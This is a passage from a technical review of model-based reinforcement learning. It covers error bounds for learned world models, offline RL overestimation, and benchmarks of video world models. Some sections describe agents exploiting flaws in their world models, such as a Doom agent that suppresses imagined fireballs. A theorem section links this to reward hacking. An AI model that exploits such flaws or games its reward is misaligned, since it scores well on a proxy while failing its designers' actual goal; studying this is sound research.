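With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With the same model and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee.

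Part of this growth comes from the proof. It allows the model to misplace a fresh 1 percent of probability at every step, which adds up to 200 percent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of the overlap, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the real world still agree. At least 99 percent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 37 percent is left after 100 steps and 13 percent after 200. The value error is then at most

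1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it exactly. In reality, the block stays on the table forever and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, the block falls off with probability δ at each step, and the agent receives nothing afterwards. The model's error therefore has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ).

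The two bounds nearly agree when δ is much smaller than 1−γ. The tight bound matters when δ is about as large as 1−γ or larger, because the model then probably makes an error within the effective horizon. For γ = 0.999, the old bound is ten times the highest possible value, so it is uninformative. The tight bound is 909, below the maximum of 1,000, but an error that large would still ruin most plans.

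So far the policy was fixed, but an agent that uses the model to choose its policy can lose twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), discussed in the next section, uses the tight bound to derive a "safe horizon" for such choices.

### Predictions that start from predictions

The lemma assumes that everything after the model's first mistake goes as badly as possible. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses a simple video game called Shooter to show how a learned model can come close to this worst case. The agent moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets. It loses 1 point for each bullet it fires and earns 10 for hitting a target. Each target has a small bullseye that slides back and forth and is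 worth another 10 points.

The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict the bullseye's next position, though it can predict everything else perfectly. This flaw seems minor because the agent could still score well by hitting the targets anywhere.

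But when the model generates a rollout, the wrongly placed pixels become part of its next input. The game never produces images like this, so the model hasn't trained on them, and its next prediction contains more errors. After a few steps the targets dissolve. The model gives a low probability to any target lasting longer, so it is useless for planning where to shoot, even though no other model of its type has a lower one-step error.

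This is distributional shift without any change in the environment. The block-pushing robot's model might predict a position in which the block overlaps the arm by two millimetres. There are no real data on what happens next, because the block and arm cannot overlap.

Talvitie's remedy resembles DAgger, which trains an imitator on the states that the imitator itself reaches. The model and the game run side by side with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the game's next real image from the model's own previous image, which may contain errors. In Shooter, a model of the same limited type can make the same mistakes on real images but still give sensible predictions after a malformed one. Talvitie proves that the model's error when predicting from its own images bounds the value error more tightly than the ordinary one-step error does.

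The proof applies only to deterministic environments and rollout policies that ignore the current state. In a random environment, the training procedure can penalize a model for correct predictions. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. If the real coin shows heads and the model's simulated coin shows tails, a perfect model predicts that the simulated coin will still show tails at the next step. The training procedure counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads.

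### Why scarce data favours a shorter horizon

An agent can also limit the effect of model errors by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning over a shorter horizon than the task's real one can lead to a better policy.

Suppose the robot can take a reward of 1 now or try a detour that, if it works, gives a reward of 3 after five steps. The detour works 20 percent of the time, and the owner's discount factor is 0.99. The detour is then worth 0.57, so the robot should take the immediate reward. But the robot has tried the detour only five times. If two or more tries succeeded, it estimates the success rate at 40 percent or more and chooses the detour. There is a 26 percent chance of this. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.9 instead,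 it takes at least three successes to mislead it, and the chance drops to 6 percent.

A shorter horizon can make the robot reject a worthwhile plan. If the detour worked half the time, it would be worth 1.43 to the owner, but a robot planning with γ = 0.9 would value it at 0.89 and reject it even with perfect knowledge. A short horizon therefore helps most when data are scarce, and the designer can lengthen it as the model improves.

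Jiang and colleagues explain this with the theory of overfitting, in which a learner with many options and little data tends to pick one that fits the noise. With γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts about the next state. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some model, so errors in the estimated model can lead the agent to more wrong policies. The planning horizon therefore controls the complexity of the policies an agent can learn, much as the number of parameters controls the complexity of a statistical model.

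### Short rollouts from real states

For an agent that trains on imagined experience, the classic remedy is to start many short rollouts from real states instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built the algorithm MBPO (model-based policy optimization) on this idea. MBPO collects real experience and fits an ensemble of models to it. It then picks states at random from the real data and runs the models forward from each under the current policy for k steps, so an error has only k steps to grow. It trains the policy on the results with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method.

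Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from such rollouts. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's one-step error under the current policy. With rewards of up to 1, their limit simplifies to

2γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + 2kε_m/(1−γ).

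Longer rollouts reduce the part of the limit that comes from outdated data, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but they increase the part that comes from model error. For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.002 and ε_m = 0.001, the limit is 40 without a model, 34 with rollouts of 69 steps, and 45 with rollouts of 200 steps.

Comparing k = 0 with k = 1 in this formula shows that a single imagined step lowers the limit only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. An agent can measure its model's error only on the data it has, so without further assumptions, Janner and colleagues had to add 2ε_π to that error to allow for the change of policy. The total is always larger than ε_π, so the best rollout length was zero, which meant not using the model at all. They therefore measured how fast the error actually grew as the policy moved away from the model's training data. The error grew more slowly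 for models trained on more data, which justified short rollouts.

On simulated robots, MBPO needed far less experience than model-free methods. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 steps as the model-free method SAC did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the policy less well than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Giving SAC the same number of training updates without a model sped it up only slightly, so MBPO's advantage came partly from the model-generated data.

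An agent that counted only the rewards within a few imagined steps would become short-sighted, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates with rollouts of almost no steps. MBPO avoids this with a separately learned value estimate, which covers everything after the rollout ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this approach to a structural model in economics that analysts trust only near conditions they have observed. The value estimate has its own errors, so short rollouts move part of the problem from the world model to the value estimate.

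Newer methods replace the fixed schedule. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the agent learn how much error builds up around each state and set the planning horizon accordingly. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) point out that a model doesn't improve equally everywhere, so a single rollout length is too long in some places and too short in others. Their algorithm, MACURA, ends a rollout when the ensemble's predictions of the next state differ too much. On simulated robots, it learned faster than MBPO and similar methods and produced better final policies.

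In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) limit changes to the policy instead of limiting the rollout. Each update can multiply an action's probability only by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, if the old policy chose an action 10 percent of the time, the new one must choose it between 8 and 12 percent of the time. This keeps the agent near states where its model has data. They prove that such updates improve the policy if the model's errors there are small enough. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat PPO.

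All of these methods deal with states that are unfamiliar because the policy or the rollout has moved away from the training data. They help less when someone replaces the table. A short rollout that starts from a real position on the new plastic table still uses the old table's friction, so its predictions are wrong from the first step.

### Which errors matter

The bounds above depend on the size of a model's errors, but errors of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the robot earns a reward at every step for keeping the block moving. In the middle of the table it earns 0.52 per step and the block never falls. Near the edge it earns 1 per step, but the block has a 1 percent chance of falling off at each step, which ends the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the middle is worth 52 and the edge 50.3. If the chance of falling is 0.9 percent in the model, the edge's estimated value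 is 52.9, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point reverses the ranking.

That mistake lowers the robot's expected total reward by less than 2, because the two options are nearly tied. But if the middle gives a reward of 0.6 per step and the model estimates the probability of falling at 0.5 percent, the edge appears to be worth 66.9 and the middle 60. Choosing the edge then lowers the expected total by almost 10, even though the model's one-step error is still only half a percentage point.

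Now suppose the model predicts that a fallen block always lands to the left of the table, when it always lands to the right. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Yet the error changes none of the robot's choices, because the robot gets no reward for a block on the floor on either side.

An exact version of the simulation lemma, in lecture slides by Jamieson, explains the difference. The value error is a discounted sum of terms (P − P̂)V, each of which is the gap between the real and the predicted average value of the next state. Moving probability between two worthless states leaves this gap at zero. In the edge example, a small amount of probability moves between a state worth about 50 and a state worth nothing, and the resulting error adds up at every step.

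Designers usually train models to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, without considering value. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward of an agent that planned with it. Agents with more accurate models tended to earn more when the test data came from expert runs, but this relation did not hold on data that covered more of the possible states. The researchers also adjusted only the last layer of one pole model, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the agent fail. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's measured accuracy rose slightly.

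This attack shows that such models exist, though ordinary training may rarely produce one so bad. Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting errors near an expert's path more heavily. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Agents whose models had trained only on points very close to the path did worse because they could not cope with small deviations.

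*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms of the mismatch. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may behave in a way that never exposes an inaccurate model's errors. Its method trains the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. Training for accuracy becomes a problem when the model cannot be accurate everywhere. A perfect model would serve any purpose, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that one-step data contain everything an ideal learner needs.

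### Models that predict only value

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formally defines when a model's errors are harmless. For a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the *Bellman update* is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of such functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. The model that puts fallen blocks on the wrong side of the table is value equivalent to the real world for every function that gives the same value whichever side the blocks are on.

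The more policies and functions a model must be right for, the fewer models qualify. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 numbers that can vary freely. If it must be right for four independent policies and five independent functions, at most 200 remain free. With ten functions instead of five, only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also prove that training for accuracy can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. A model with limited capacity may use it on details such as where blocks land.

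MuZero, the game-playing system from the first section, is the best-known application of this idea. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its model to predict rewards, values and good moves over five imagined steps. The model's internal states don't have to correspond to anything on the board or screen. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had been given the rules, and it set a new record on 57 Atari games. In Go, it planned as well as a system with a perfect model even when it searched for a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little.

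He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model is value equivalent in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 80 agents on three simple deterministic games and compared predicted with actual rewards over sequences of up to ten actions. Predictions for one or two steps were nearly perfect, but errors grew with length, even for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were larger for action sequences that this policy would rarely choose.

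Jinke He and colleagues then let the agents search with the model without guidance from the learned policy. The search failed completely in two of the games, although it worked with a perfect model. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its search favours moves that the learned policy already considers likely, and the model is more accurate for those. The experiments used small games and a simplified search, so they don't contradict the results in Go. But they suggest that part of MuZero's success comes from rarely using its model to evaluate unfamiliar behaviour.

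A model that is accurate only for certain policies and values is vulnerable when either changes. If the owner starts rewarding blocks that land to the right of the table, previously harmless errors in the robot's model of falling blocks make it useless, even though the physics has not changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar point about changes in the environment. Fitting a model closely to the experience of one policy is often acceptable for a single fixed task, but after a change the agent needs accurate predictions for behaviour it has not yet learned.

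## Why does optimization find a model's mistakes?

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in the forecasts that analysts prepare for decision makers. It can arise wherever an agent optimizes an imperfect estimate, whether from a world model or a learned value function.

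### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the robot compares 100 ways to push the block, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it overestimates that option's value by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with 3 options, 1.54 with 10 and about 4.9 with a million, so it grows slowly as the robot compares more options.

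Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the expected disappointment is never negative if each estimate is unbiased. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher than that option's. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best one, whose error is zero on average.

The disappointment is smaller if the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the robot picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, these figures are 98 percent and 0.07. (The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00.) Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If the robot misjudges the friction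 in a way that raises all 100 estimates equally, its choice stays the same.

The effect is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, as they usually are outside the training distribution. Suppose the robot has practiced 90 of the pushes, which are each worth 1, and estimates their values with an error of 0.1. The other 10 go along the edge of the table, where it has little data. They are each worth 0, and the error is 1. The highest estimate among the practiced pushes will be about 1.25, and the highest among the edge pushes about 1.54. The robot will pick an edge push about two times in three, even though all the edge pushes are worse than the practiced ones.

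Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward a prior expectation and moves noisier estimates further. If the robot assumes in advance that values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, it should multiply its estimates for practiced pushes by 0.99 and those for edge pushes by 0.5. It then picks an edge push only about 7 percent of the time. But the robot has to know how noisy each estimate is, and agents often don't know this in unfamiliar situations.

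### The value of actions nobody tried

Many model-free agents learn a *Q-function*, which estimates the return Q(s,a) that follows from taking action a in state s. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the standard algorithm, *Q-learning*, moves Q(s,a) toward

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).

The maximum covers every action a′, including actions that never appear in the data for s′. A neural network extrapolates values for those actions from other actions and states. The maximum tends to select values that are too high, and the update then passes them back to the preceding state.

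In offline reinforcement learning, overestimates can grow without limit. Suppose that in every state, the network rates some untried action 5 percent higher than the recorded one. Leaving rewards aside, with a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the values by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds they are 48 times as high. An agent that could still interact with its environment would try the overrated action, receive less than it expected and correct the estimate.

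Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting errors *extrapolation error*. They tested DDPG, a method that trains a policy to choose the actions its Q-function rates highest, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned from the same growing dataset, but only one collected the data by acting in the environment. The other did much worse in every trial. The data showed the results of the first agent's choices, so training on it corrected the first agent's mistakes but not necessarily the second's.

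In another experiment, DDPG trained on a million steps from an expert soon switched to actions the expert never took, because the Q-function overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. A million steps with a lot of random variation did not solve the problem either, because the value estimates were still unstable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures on Atari games, where existing methods trained on one policy's data did worse than that policy.

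### Restricting the choice or lowering the estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), restricts which actions the agent can consider. In its simplest version, the maximum in the Q-learning update covers only actions that the dataset contains for s′. In continuous control tasks, the same state rarely occurs twice, so BCQ trains a network to generate candidate actions similar to those in the data. A second network can adjust each candidate slightly, and the agent picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is close to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

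Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the simple version of BCQ finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. If the data consist of complete episodes, this policy is at least as good as the one that collected them, starting from any recorded state. One example of each transition is enough because the outcome never varies, whereas a random environment may require infinitely many. On simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every test. When trained on data from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise, it did much better than that expert. Behaviour cloning did better than BCQ only on clean expert data.

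*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves all actions available but changes how the agent learns their values. To the usual training error, it adds a penalty of

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) of the recorded actions],

where α sets the strength. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is large when some action looks much better than the recorded ones.

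Suppose a state has one recorded action with a Q-value of 1 and one untried action with a Q-value of 3. The penalty is 2.13α. It pushes the untried value down and the recorded value up, each with a gradient of size 0.88α. The usual training error keeps the recorded action's value close to its real outcomes. The untried action has no outcomes in the data to hold its value in place, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains, so its value falls. When it reaches 0, with the recorded value still at 1, the gradient has shrunk to 0.27α.

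Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its real value. The proof covers value tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They also compared estimates with real returns on data from a mediocre policy for the hopping robot:

| Method | Estimated minus real value |
|---|---|
| Lowest estimate of 2 Q-networks | 26 trillion |
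| Lowest estimate of 10 Q-networks | 1.1 trillion |
| Lowest estimate of 20 Q-networks | 885,000 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 4.3 |
| CQL | −7.5 |
| CQL without the term for recorded actions | −157 |

Taking the lowest of several estimates is a common precaution against overestimation, but it failed here, probably because all the networks overestimated the same actions. CQL's advantage in return was largest on mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert data for the hopping robot, it scored 110 and the best earlier method scored 11, where 100 is roughly an expert's score. CQL did worse than behaviour cloning on some other datasets, including one for a simulated hand that turns a pen, where cloning scored 57 and CQL about 40.

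BCQ and CQL reduce the harm from overestimates by favouring actions similar to those in the recorded data. If the best action is missing from that data, the two methods will probably fail to choose it.

### Winning inside the model

A policy that trains in a world model can also find mistakes in the model's predictions. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game *Doom*, on a level where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the real game because it usually leads to states far from the training data, where the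 model is wrong.

They made such tricks harder to find by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. A policy that relies on a precise quirk of the model will then fail more often, even in the imagined game. But if the temperature is too high, the game becomes too difficult for the agent to learn anything, so the designer must find a suitable value by experiment.

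At a very low temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained there usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the model. In the real game they did worse than random play, which scores about 210 according to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work. Unlike in the fireball trick, the agent did not have to search for a flaw. Every policy got the same perfect score in the model, so training never rewarded dodging.

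### When a perfect model makes things worse

Fixing the world model doesn't always solve the problem, because the agent may be exploiting an error in its value estimates instead. Many offline methods train their policies and value estimates on short rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does. Some, such as MOPO (covered in a later section), also penalize the agent for going where the model is uncertain. The usual justification is that any remaining failures come from errors in the model.

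Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. Even though the simulator is a perfect model, the score of a leading method fell from 115 to 8 on one dataset for a two-legged walking robot, and from 113 to 6 on one for a hopping robot. Scores for a running robot fell much less, and on one dataset did not fall at all. Because a perfect model has no uncertainty, all methods that rely on penalizing uncertainty become the same algorithm in this test and fail in the same way.

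Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. Suppose all the recorded states are in the middle of the table, rollouts last five steps, and the block needs at least five steps to reach the edge. A rollout can reach the edge but always ends there. The estimated value of the edge affects the values of the states before it, but the agent never experiences what happens after the edge, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for the edge, which brings more uncorrected values into training. Sims and colleagues call states that rollouts reach only on their last step *edge-of-reach* states.

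Two observations support this explanation. First, in the benchmark runs where value estimates exploded, the imagined rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the real ones. Model errors would have had to produce rewards of around 100 million to explain those estimates. Second, in a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, the agent's performance improved at first, then collapsed as it learned to aim for edge-of-reach states. Supplying the correct values for only those states, which were 0.4 percent of the states in training, prevented the collapse.

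Their own method, RAVL, trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate for each next state. The networks' estimates differ more for states they have never trained on, so the lowest one is pessimistic there. With the perfect model, RAVL scored 104 on the walking data and 107 on the hopping data. Taking the lowest estimate failed in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, but RAVL also trains its networks to differ from one another. Its imagined data also come from the current policy, so fewer of the actions it evaluates are unfamiliar.

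Sims and colleagues also found that the older methods' penalties for model uncertainty tend to be high where the Q-networks disagree. They conclude that these penalties worked mostly by accident, because they kept agents away from edge-of-reach states. This conclusion is plausible for their benchmarks, where learned models are very accurate. In less predictable environments, an agent may well face both problems, and Sims and colleagues suggest combining RAVL with a penalty for model uncertainty there.

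### Plans for impossible situations

Some planners first choose a target situation and then look for a way to reach it. If a generative model proposes the targets, some of them may be impossible. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that most such agents trust whatever targets they generate, and calls the resulting behaviour "delusional planning". The block-pushing robot might aim for a position in which the block overlaps its own arm. It might also aim for a spot behind a barrier that is currently closed, which Zhao would class as a temporarily infeasible target.

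An impossible target can easily look like the best one because the agent has never reached it, so no experience contradicts a high estimate of its value. Zhao's solution is a separate network that learns to estimate whether the agent can reach a target, so the planner can reject those it can't. This improved performance considerably in several kinds of planning agents. But the network also has to judge unfamiliar targets, so it can make mistakes too.

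### A theorem about exploitable models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a wrong model must mislead an agent that optimizes in it. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

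In other words, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The slightly wrong model in the previous section did this when it ranked the edge of the table above the middle. A model that underestimates every policy but keeps them in the right order is not exploitable in this sense.

Two kinds of model are exceptions to the theorem. A model is *equivalent* to the real world if it ranks all the policies in the same way, and *trivial* if it gives them all the same value, as the *Doom* model did at low temperature. Every other model is exploitable, provided that the policies do not all have the same real value and that the set of policies contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities.

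The proof compares *gradients*, which describe how the return changes as the action probabilities change. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. In reality, the return rises by 1 per unit of x and by 0.2 per unit of y. In the model, it rises by 1 per unit of x and by 0.1 per unit of y. Raising either probability increases the return both in reality and in the model, but the model undervalues y relative to x. If the agent lowers x by 0.015 and raises y by 0.1, the real return rises by 0.005 and the modelled return falls by 0.005. The model therefore ranks the policies before and after this change in the wrong order.

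An agent can find such a change wherever the two gradients point in different directions. The remaining possibility is that they point in the same direction for every policy in some small region. With finitely many states and actions, the return is one polynomial in the action probabilities divided by another, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The paper uses this to prove that in this case the model ranks all policies correctly, which makes it equivalent to the real world.

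Wrongly ranked pairs occur even among nearly optimal policies, not only among bad ones that no sensible algorithm would produce. Any policy close enough to an optimal one is itself nearly optimal, so the set of nearly optimal policies contains small regions of the kind the theorem requires, however strictly one defines "nearly". The theorem also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

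A wrong ranking under this extension may do little harm. If two policies both have real returns within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one reduces the return by at most 0.1. The danger is a policy that is nearly optimal in the model but far from optimal in reality, as in *Doom*, and the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that chooses from a finite list of policies, such as only deterministic ones. The paper leaves open exactly when such an agent can avoid wrongly ranked pairs.

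### Wrong models and wrong rewards

The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote down and badly on the one the designer meant. Their definition compares two reward functions in the same environment, while the new one compares two transition models with the same reward. They had already proved that reward hacking is possible on the same large sets of policies. Their proof doesn't apply to transition models, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, but the gradient argument covers both cases.

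Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. If a model wrongly predicts a higher return for policy π′ than for policy π, one can construct a false reward function that gives positive reward to the states and actions that π′ visits more often than π does in the real world. An agent with that reward function would still choose π′ over π even if its model were perfect.

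The reverse is not always possible. Suppose the robot has two buttons and its owner wants it to press the left-hand one, but the reward is for pressing the right-hand one. The robot will press the wrong button, and no error about how blocks move could cause this, because the reward doesn't depend on where the block is. Skalse and colleagues also showed that for a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a different reward that is safe to optimize. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee this for models. Its counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible model ranks the task's three available policies correctly.

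### The safe horizon

In practice, a wrong ranking matters only if the difference is large enough. The paper therefore calls a model *ε-exploitable* if reality prefers π to π′ by more than ε while the model prefers π′ to π by more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, as in the previous section but over all actions as well as all states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No set of policies contains such a pair if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

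H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. The proof uses the tight version of the simulation lemma, whose error bound reaches ε at this horizon. If the model's error on every policy is at most ε, it cannot turn a real gap of more than ε between two policies into a predicted gap of more than ε in the opposite direction, because that would take a combined error of more than 2ε.

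| One-step error δ | Tolerance ε | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 101 |

With a model ten times as accurate, an agent can plan only about three times as far ahead. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that agents with little data should plan over shorter horizons.

A simple example shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. The robot earns 1 per step while the block stays on the table. In reality, soft pushes are safe and hard pushes have a 1 percent chance per step of knocking the block off, but the model has these reversed. With an effective horizon of 11, always pushing softly is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while always pushing hard is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the model. The model therefore reverses a gap of exactly 1, and the gap grows with the horizon.

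Most models are probably less harmful than this. The paper compares the formula with two exploitable models of a three-state task, with an effective horizon of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversed gap was 0.66, far below the theoretical limit of 8.79. In the other, δ was smaller, at 0.64, but the gap was larger, at 4.35, with a limit of 8.52. So δ alone is a poor guide to how badly a particular model will mislead an agent. Both examples are tiny, and the theorems require finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot with continuous positions and forces.

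The formula is also hard to use because δ is the largest error anywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. If the robot's model has δ = 0.01 on the old table, the designer can rely on 11 steps there. On the plastic table, the model may predict the wrong position for the block nearly every time, which would make δ close to 1. With the same tolerance, the safe horizon would be 2 steps.

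## How well do today's learned world models predict unfamiliar situations?

The safe horizon in the previous section depends on a model's largest error in any situation, which nobody can measure for a realistic model. But researchers can measure how well a model predicts a chosen set of situations, and in 2026 several groups did this for models that learn from video. These models can be accurate enough to plan with or to train policies in when the situation is close to their training data. They are much less accurate when the scene looks different or the robot's action fails.

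### Success close to the training data

Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent learned entirely inside a world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their *Minecraft* agent, Dreamer 4, the same way in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Other agents keep the model after training and use it to plan. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) compared several of these planning agents on the same tasks in *stable-worldmodel*. In the main task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until the scene matches a goal image.

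Each model has an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates how those numbers change after an action. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this 30 times. The agent carries out all 25 steps of the resulting plan before planning again, and it has 50 steps in total, so it plans twice.

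All the models learned from the same expert demonstrations. When the starting positions and goals also came from expert data, the planner succeeded in 94 percent of trials with the LeWM model, 92 percent with DINO-WM and 78 percent with PLDM. Behaviour cloning, which uses no world model, succeeded in 75 percent. On a second task, in which a simulated arm moves a cube, behaviour cloning reached 84 percent and only DINO-WM did better, at 86 percent.

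Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, succeeded on Push-T only 12 percent of the time. The same code performed about as well as SAC or better on nine simulated control tasks where it could collect new data as it learned. Maes and colleagues suspect that with a fixed dataset, TD-MPC2 chooses actions that the data doesn't cover and its model mispredicts the results. In a plot of the model's internal states, TD-MPC2's runs soon leave the region that the expert's runs cover, which supports this explanation.

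Video models can also help engineers test robot policies. Testing on real robots is slow. One project cited in *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out 240 runs of four policies in a conventional simulator and had their video model predict the outcomes. The runs covered three tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. Across the 24 combinations of policy, task and version, the predicted and simulated success rates had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

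### Mild changes and large losses

The high scores on Push-T came from situations like those in the demonstrations. Maes and colleagues also took starting positions and goals from runs of a random policy, which leaves the block in places where an expert rarely puts it. They then changed one property of the scene at a time.

| Planning success, percent | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 94 | 78 | 92 |
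| Random-policy data, scene unchanged | 51 | 51 | 20 |
| … new background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| … new colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| … new colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| … new colour of the target mark | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| … new size of the pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| … new size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| … new size of the target mark | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| … new shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
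| … new shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| … new angle of the pusher | 14 | 22 | 12 |
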